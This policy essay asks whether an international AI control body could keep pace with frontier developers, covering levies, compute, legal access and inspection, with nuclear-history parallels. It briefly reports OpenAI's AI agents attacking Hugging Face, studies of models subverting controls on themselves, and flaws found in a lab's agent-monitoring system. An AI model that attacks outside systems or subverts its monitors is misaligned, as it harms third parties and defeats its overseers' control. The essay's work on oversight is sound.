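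That delay matters more than it did in 2022, because companies now use unreleased models for their own research. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, but even a much smaller gain would give the company an advantage that no outsider could buy. The body might see such a model months later, after the company had used it to build the next one.

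### If the frontier is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence that this is happening. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had 11 weeks to study internal test results, staffing and compute use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks.

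METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

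If the company speeds up and the body does not, the body starts falling further behind at once, but its lag measured in months does not grow at first. Suppose the body is one year behind when the company doubles its pace. Twelve months later, the body reaches the level the company was at when it sped up, so it is still one year behind, but that year now contains twice as much progress. From then on, the lag grows by six months every year.

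This assumes that the body cannot speed up as well, but followers seem to have sped up so far. AISI concluded in December that the gap on hacking had broadly held since July. Open-weight developers can also use AI in their research, and so could the body, though with weaker models than the leaders have.

The METR study also provides some evidence about secret methods. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that its rivals would gain a good deal from what it knows. Outsiders can't tell whether that knowledge is worth a factor of three, as in the example, or much more or less.

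### A levy on developers

Governments could fund the body by taxing the companies it oversees. A 1 per cent tax on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced for 2026 would raise about $5 billion a year, roughly ten times the IAEA's regular budget. That would pay for a training run of 10^27 operations and a fair number of experiments, but not for several competing research programmes like those the companies run.

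Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund that compensates the victims of tanker spills. With a similar levy on the AI industry, an AI body would not have to depend entirely on governments that pay late.

A levy would also grow with the industry, unlike a fixed budget. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The companies spend much of this money on compute, so a body whose budget stayed level, as the IAEA's did in 2026, would soon be unable to compete.

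The main obstacle is that most of the money would come from one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Congress would have to let an international body tax America's most valuable companies, partly so that the body could compete with them. The tax would also give the body a financial interest in the growth of an industry it might need to slow down.

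### Reserved and pooled compute

Companies could instead contribute computing time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, partly because officials can detect it, measure it and deny it to people. Officials could use that power to decide who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing access or spreading AI development more widely. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

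A reserved share would give the body modern chips without years of construction. Belfield suggests that governments let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Governments could also require these companies to contribute computing time. But the share would have to be large to support frontier training. If the body had one per cent of the leader's compute, R would be 100, and the simple formula gives a lag of five years if g is 2.5. One per cent would be ample for testing, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

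The body would also be using computers owned by the companies it was checking. A host company might see which tests the body was preparing, or find technical reasons to move it to slower machines. The body could reduce this risk by testing each company's models on another company's chips, if the models' owner agreed to let the weights leave its own computers.

Pooling national computers avoids dependence on the companies. Isambard-AI and JUPITER together would give an R of about 10, but engineers would find it hard to train a single model across machines in two countries, and other scientists would object to losing them. The European gigafactories, which the Commission wants to equip with about 100,000 advanced chips each, would contribute more. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, the leader's cluster would already be almost three times the size of one gigafactory. If the gigafactory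 took two years to build and the leader's compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the leader's cluster would be about 18 times the gigafactory's size by the time it opened. Newer chips would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

A joint project to build frontier models, such as the Western partnership Belfield proposes, would solve the problem of access by using the companies' own compute. But it would then be one of the leading developers, and someone else would have to inspect it.

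### A right to examine unreleased models

The cheapest remedy is a law requiring companies to let the body test their models before release. This would remove the lag in access, at least for the models the body is allowed to see, and the body would need compute only to run them. AISI already tests unreleased models from the leading companies with a far smaller staff and budget than theirs, though it relies on their cooperation.

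When access is voluntary, the companies set the terms. METR had more access at Anthropic than most outsiders get, but Lorica notes that it still could not freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. A legal right to access could set the minimum that every developer must give the body and specify whether that includes model weights.

The body would also have to learn that a model existed. Requiring companies to report training compute, another measure that Sastry and colleagues describe, would help. If a company reported a run of 10^27 operations in March and had offered no new model for testing by June, the body would know to ask what had happened to the model from that run. Without such reports, a right to test would mostly cover models that companies had already decided to show.

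Such a law would need the consent of very few governments, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. This makes it simpler to negotiate than a levy or a shared laboratory that dozens of countries must finance, but either the United States or China could in practice block it. Either government might fear that the other would learn its companies' methods through the inspectors.

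The timing of the right of access matters as much as its scope. If companies had to submit a model only before selling it, they could first use it privately for months to speed up their research or look for weaknesses in other people's software. To judge the most capable models in existence, an international body would need access from the day a company's own staff started using them.

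## What a control body must know to detect cheating

A legal right to examine every model from its first day of use would give a control body far more access than outsiders have now. Supporters of a research mandate think its inspectors would still miss things, because they wouldn't understand everything they saw. Supporters of borrowed expertise think inspectors who can go anywhere and question anyone will learn what they need. Each side can cite supporting cases, partly because detecting cheating involves at least four different tasks.

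| Task | A nuclear example | What inspectors have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared work | Is any plutonium missing from this plant? | How the plant and its accounts work |
| Finding hidden work | Is there another plant that nobody has declared? | What such a plant needs, what traces it leaves and where to look |
| Recognizing a new method | Could this ordinary workshop be enriching uranium? | Which unfamiliar methods might work |
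| Redrawing the line between safe and dangerous | Could this supposedly harmless material explode? | What a violator could do with things the rules allow |

Inspectors need training and good access to check declared work, and information from many sources to find hidden work. Advanced knowledge matters most for recognizing new methods and redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work, the two tasks on which the 1946 argument for research mainly relied. Later events show where such knowledge came from and how much it helped.

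### The gas centrifuge

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that enrichment plants might not always be huge, and said those responsible for preventing atomic war "must be the first to know" about technical advances. The gas centrifuge proved the warning right. American scientists had tried centrifuges during the war but dropped them, partly because the machines kept breaking down. In the Soviet Union, captured German and Austrian engineers, including Gernot Zippe, developed a much simpler machine in the early 1950s. Its thin rotor spun on a needle while a magnet steadied the top, so there was very little friction.

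Zippe went home in 1956 and later rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia for the US government. The United States had the best-funded nuclear laboratories in the world, but it learned about this design from a returning prisoner.

A centrifuge plant uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that a diffusion plant needs for the same output. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a warehouse and use about as much power as a supermarket. The 1946 plan relied on power demand as a clue to secret enrichment plants, and the centrifuge largely removed that clue.

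Other countries learned about hidden centrifuge plants in several ways:

| Plant | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| Kahuta, Pakistan | Late 1970s | Western governments noticed Pakistan buying specialized electrical equipment |
| Natanz, Iran | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group named the site in public |
| Libya's unfinished plant | 2003 | Intelligence agencies followed Khan's supply network and intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts |
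| Fordow, Iran | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site, and Iran declared it days before their governments made it public |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

At Yongbyon, the visitors saw a hall that their hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges, in a building that satellites had photographed many times. International inspectors did not find the plant first in any of the five cases, and knowing more about enrichment would not by itself have led them to it. They needed informants, trade records and intelligence.

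Some technical knowledge was still essential. A customs officer who sees an order for frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors, has to know that centrifuges use them. An inspectorate could learn this from countries that ran centrifuges. But the table includes only plants that somebody found, and if a plant used an unknown method, nobody would know which purchases to look for.

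### How the United States detected the 1949 Soviet test

In April 1947 Oppenheimer told the UN that a security agency would want to know whether it could reliably detect an atomic explosion in a remote area. The US Air Force took on the problem later that year. It tried several methods during the three US bomb tests at Eniwetok in 1948 and found that aircraft carrying paper filters could collect radioactive dust far from the explosions.

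On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. Chemists could date the dust because a nuclear explosion creates many radioactive substances at the same moment, and each decays at its own known rate. The proportions left in the sample pointed to a single explosion at the end of August. The dust also showed that the bomb had used plutonium. A panel that included Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

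This success supports the case for research on detection, which Oppenheimer had recommended. The work also benefited from weapons research, because the Air Force needed real explosions to practise on and the chemists needed to know what residue a plutonium bomb leaves. An agency without bombs could have relied on a country that was already testing them to provide both, as the test-ban organization later did for much of its knowledge.

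The United States did much worse at tracking the programme that led to the test. American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but its analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for one. Los Alamos knew more about atomic bombs than any other laboratory, but this expertise did not show how far Soviet engineers had got with their reactors. Inspectors at Soviet mines and plants would have had a much better idea and would have given warning before the explosion.

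### The hydrogen bomb and two misjudged materials

Oppenheimer had also wanted the agency to be free to explore fusion, although no scheme he had heard of would work. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, who were working on the problem for Los Alamos, found a workable scheme, which used the radiation from a fission bomb to compress separate fusion fuel. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet physicists worked out the same principle within a few years and tested it in 1955.

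Both governments kept the idea behind the hydrogen bomb secret, so an agency that only read published science would have learned that such bombs were possible only when one exploded. This supports the 1946 view that outsiders may not recognize a new method in time. Uranium controls would still have covered the new bomb, but an agency that didn't know the idea would have underestimated the harm a small theft of plutonium could do, because the amount needed for one ordinary atomic bomb could now trigger a much larger explosion.

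Even the scientists who built the weapons misjudged which materials were dangerous. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb whose fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the heavier form, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But it took part in the reaction, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Although Los Alamos led the field, it learned that lithium-7 was dangerous only by testing the bomb.

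Plutonium from power stations is a better example of a line that research moved. It contains more plutonium-240 than bomb-makers want. This form gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, so many people in the nuclear industry thought the material was useless for weapons. In 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, and the bomb worked. In 1947 Oppenheimer had suggested much the same experiment for denatured fuel.

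The US government did not announce the result until 1977. Other countries spent those fifteen years planning reactors and plutonium plants without knowing it. The IAEA now treats nearly all plutonium as usable in a bomb, and it can apply this rule without having done the experiment itself. But it had to rely on the US government, which chose when to disclose the result and never published the plutonium's exact composition, which some sceptics still question.

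Of the four tasks, redrawing the line best supports the 1946 argument. Inspectors who visited more power stations still could not have learned whether the plutonium would explode. That required an experiment, and the scientists who did it worked for a government with its own reasons for secrecy.

### Why inspectors can check compute

For AI, what a control body must know depends largely on whether limiting compute can do what controlling uranium would have done. Very few companies make the necessary chips, so inspectors can compare factory records with the chips they find. A frontier training run's electricity use is also hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the 290,000 needed for a 100-day run would use around 400 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city.

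Inside a declared data centre, an inspector can set an upper limit on what has happened without looking at any software:

Operations ≤ number of chips × top speed of each chip × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A hundred of them working for 100 days could do at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations, just below the 10^24 limit that several proposals use. If inspectors count the chips and make sure nobody adds any, they can rule out a larger run in that time.

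Inspectors need some technical knowledge to detect cheating. A chip can do about twice as many operations in the same time if the developer switches to less precise arithmetic, so inspectors have to know whether that works for training. A developer might also split one training run among several sites and report each part separately. These problems concern hardware and accounting, and inspectors could keep up with them without training a frontier model.

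### How better methods erode a compute limit

The number of operations is only a proxy for what a model can do. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a developer who needed C operations at the start needs only:

C / a^t

Using the estimate that needs fall by two-thirds a year, *a* is 3. A model as capable as one that took 10^27 operations would then become much easier to train in secret:

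| Years from now | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 1 | 97,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 2 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 3 | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 4 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |

A satellite can easily find a site that uses 400 megawatts, but one that uses 1.7 megawatts could be in an office block or a hospital, and faster chips would shrink it further. Uranium enrichment went through a similar change, from Oak Ridge to a centrifuge plant in a warehouse, but that took decades, and the change in AI might take five years.

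The erosion could be faster now. If a company doubles its overall rate of progress while its training compute grows no faster than before, the whole increase has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would then have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to. At that pace, compute needs that previously fell to a third in a year would fall to between a sixteenth and a twenty-seventh, and the five years in the table would shrink to about two.

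That is an extreme case. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's uncertain estimate for one company, whose secret methods a violator might not have. Methods would also be unlikely to keep improving so quickly under strict limits, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. But even the slower rate would make any fixed limit useless within a few years.

A violator could also save compute by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight model. An inspector who looks only for large new training runs would miss this.

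The control body will not be able to follow all this through published papers alone, because the companies keep their best methods secret. It would have to rediscover those methods or see them at the companies.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading companies started letting in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. These arrangements are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn about frontier AI without building it.

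Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests miss dangers from models that a company uses internally, and that the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

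Some evaluators already had more access than this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

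| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes in | Six METR staff | Teams from four organizations, including six people from Apollo |
| What they study | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate, agreed task for each organization |
| What they can use | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Materials chosen for each task, such as source code, training data and copies of models from different points in training |
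| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | The organizations publish findings, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

The material Anthropic may redact includes customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous, because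 bank examiners have legal authority and METR is there by invitation.

The tasks at OpenAI are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

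METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Such work may make models safer, but it is different from inspection.

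### What internal data showed METR

METR's November study of Anthropic is the clearest example of what access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff from August to October. They saw internal records, including the company's own forecasts, without training a frontier model themselves.

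Adding unreleased internal models and other recent models raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one model was an unusual jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to maintain.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

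The difference was important because Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. If a treaty had used the same threshold, someone who read only the public report would have concluded that the company was complying, while an inspector with the private report would have started asking questions.

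Outside expertise had been a poor substitute for these data. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have been less surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. But outsiders could not check that estimate.

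This strongly supports the view that access is enough for checking declared work. A few skilled visitors corrected a serious misjudgement in under three months, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier laboratory. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, needed only three weeks inside OpenAI to find weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

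### When a company narrows the view

The same study shows how a company can limit its inspectors. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving models and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR knew what to ask and had people on site, but it could not require Anthropic to continue.

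Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published study, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers could therefore see that evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement of it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, which gives an evaluator that depends on invitations a reason to soften its criticism.

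OpenAI's restrictions drew more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

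Employees' statements are also hard to publish. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team cannot use information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also means that if an employee reveals a serious problem, Apollo has only a lead, which it must then prove from records it may not have.

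A treaty could remove many of these obstacles by giving inspectors the right to read messages, choose whom to interview and send the control body an unredacted report, even if the public version left things out. Companies and governments could still resist, as Iran has done for two decades with the IAEA. But refusing would then be a violation that other countries could see, whereas OpenAI is free to leave Slack out of a voluntary pilot.

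### When visitors do not know what to ask

Better legal rights would not help inspectors who don't think to ask the right question. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

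A developer might find a way to train a dangerous model with a twentieth of the usual compute. Its records would show a series of modest training runs below the reporting limit. An inspector who had never heard of the method could read those records and see nothing wrong, while one who had worked on similar ideas would be more likely to ask why senior staff were paying so much attention to such small models.

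This is the 1946 argument about recognizing new ways to cheat. It is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the inspector has to come from the control body's own frontier laboratory. The embedded assessors have learned a great deal about frontier models by testing them and studying their behavior. A researcher recently hired from a company might know more about training than the body could learn from years of its own experiments. Honest employees could also explain the method, if inspectors were free to meet them and the law protected those who spoke.

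Access to cooperating companies helps least in catching organizations that admit no inspectors. METR can examine Anthropic because it knows where the company is and the company agreed to the visit. A government with an undeclared data centre would neither reveal its location nor agree to an inspection. To find it, the control body would need chip records, satellite images, informants and help from intelligence agencies, much as other countries did to find hidden centrifuges. Its visits to declared companies would help mainly by showing how small a hidden site could now be.

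### Research on verification only

A middle course would let the control body research how to catch violations but not how to build better models. Detection research of this kind exposed the Soviet atomic test of 1949. For AI, the body's staff might develop tamper-proof devices that record what chips are doing, look for ways to tell training from ordinary use, and design tests that a model cannot easily fool.

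The body could also pay a small team to try to hide a training run from the inspectors, using only what a plausible violator could buy. A similar team in nuclear inspection might have thought of using calutrons before Iraq did, because it would have been looking for any method that worked and that nobody expected.

For AI, such a team could take newly published methods, train small models with and without them, and measure how much compute each one saves. This would cost far less than frontier training and would give the body its own estimate of *a*. The estimate would have gaps, because some methods help large models much more than small ones and the companies' secret methods would be missing. The body would need to see the companies' own measurements to fill these gaps.

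METR saw measurements of this kind at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could examine estimates of algorithmic progress but not describe them in public. An international inspector with similar access could therefore learn how quickly a compute limit was becoming obsolete without rediscovering each method.

Acting on that knowledge could reveal some of it. If the body suddenly cut its limit to a tenth, developers would infer that someone had found a tenfold saving and would start looking for it. The body could avoid this by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, with enough margin to cover advances it could not discuss. The schedule would forbid some harmless work, and an unexpectedly large advance could still force the body to choose between keeping the secret and lowering the limit ahead of schedule.
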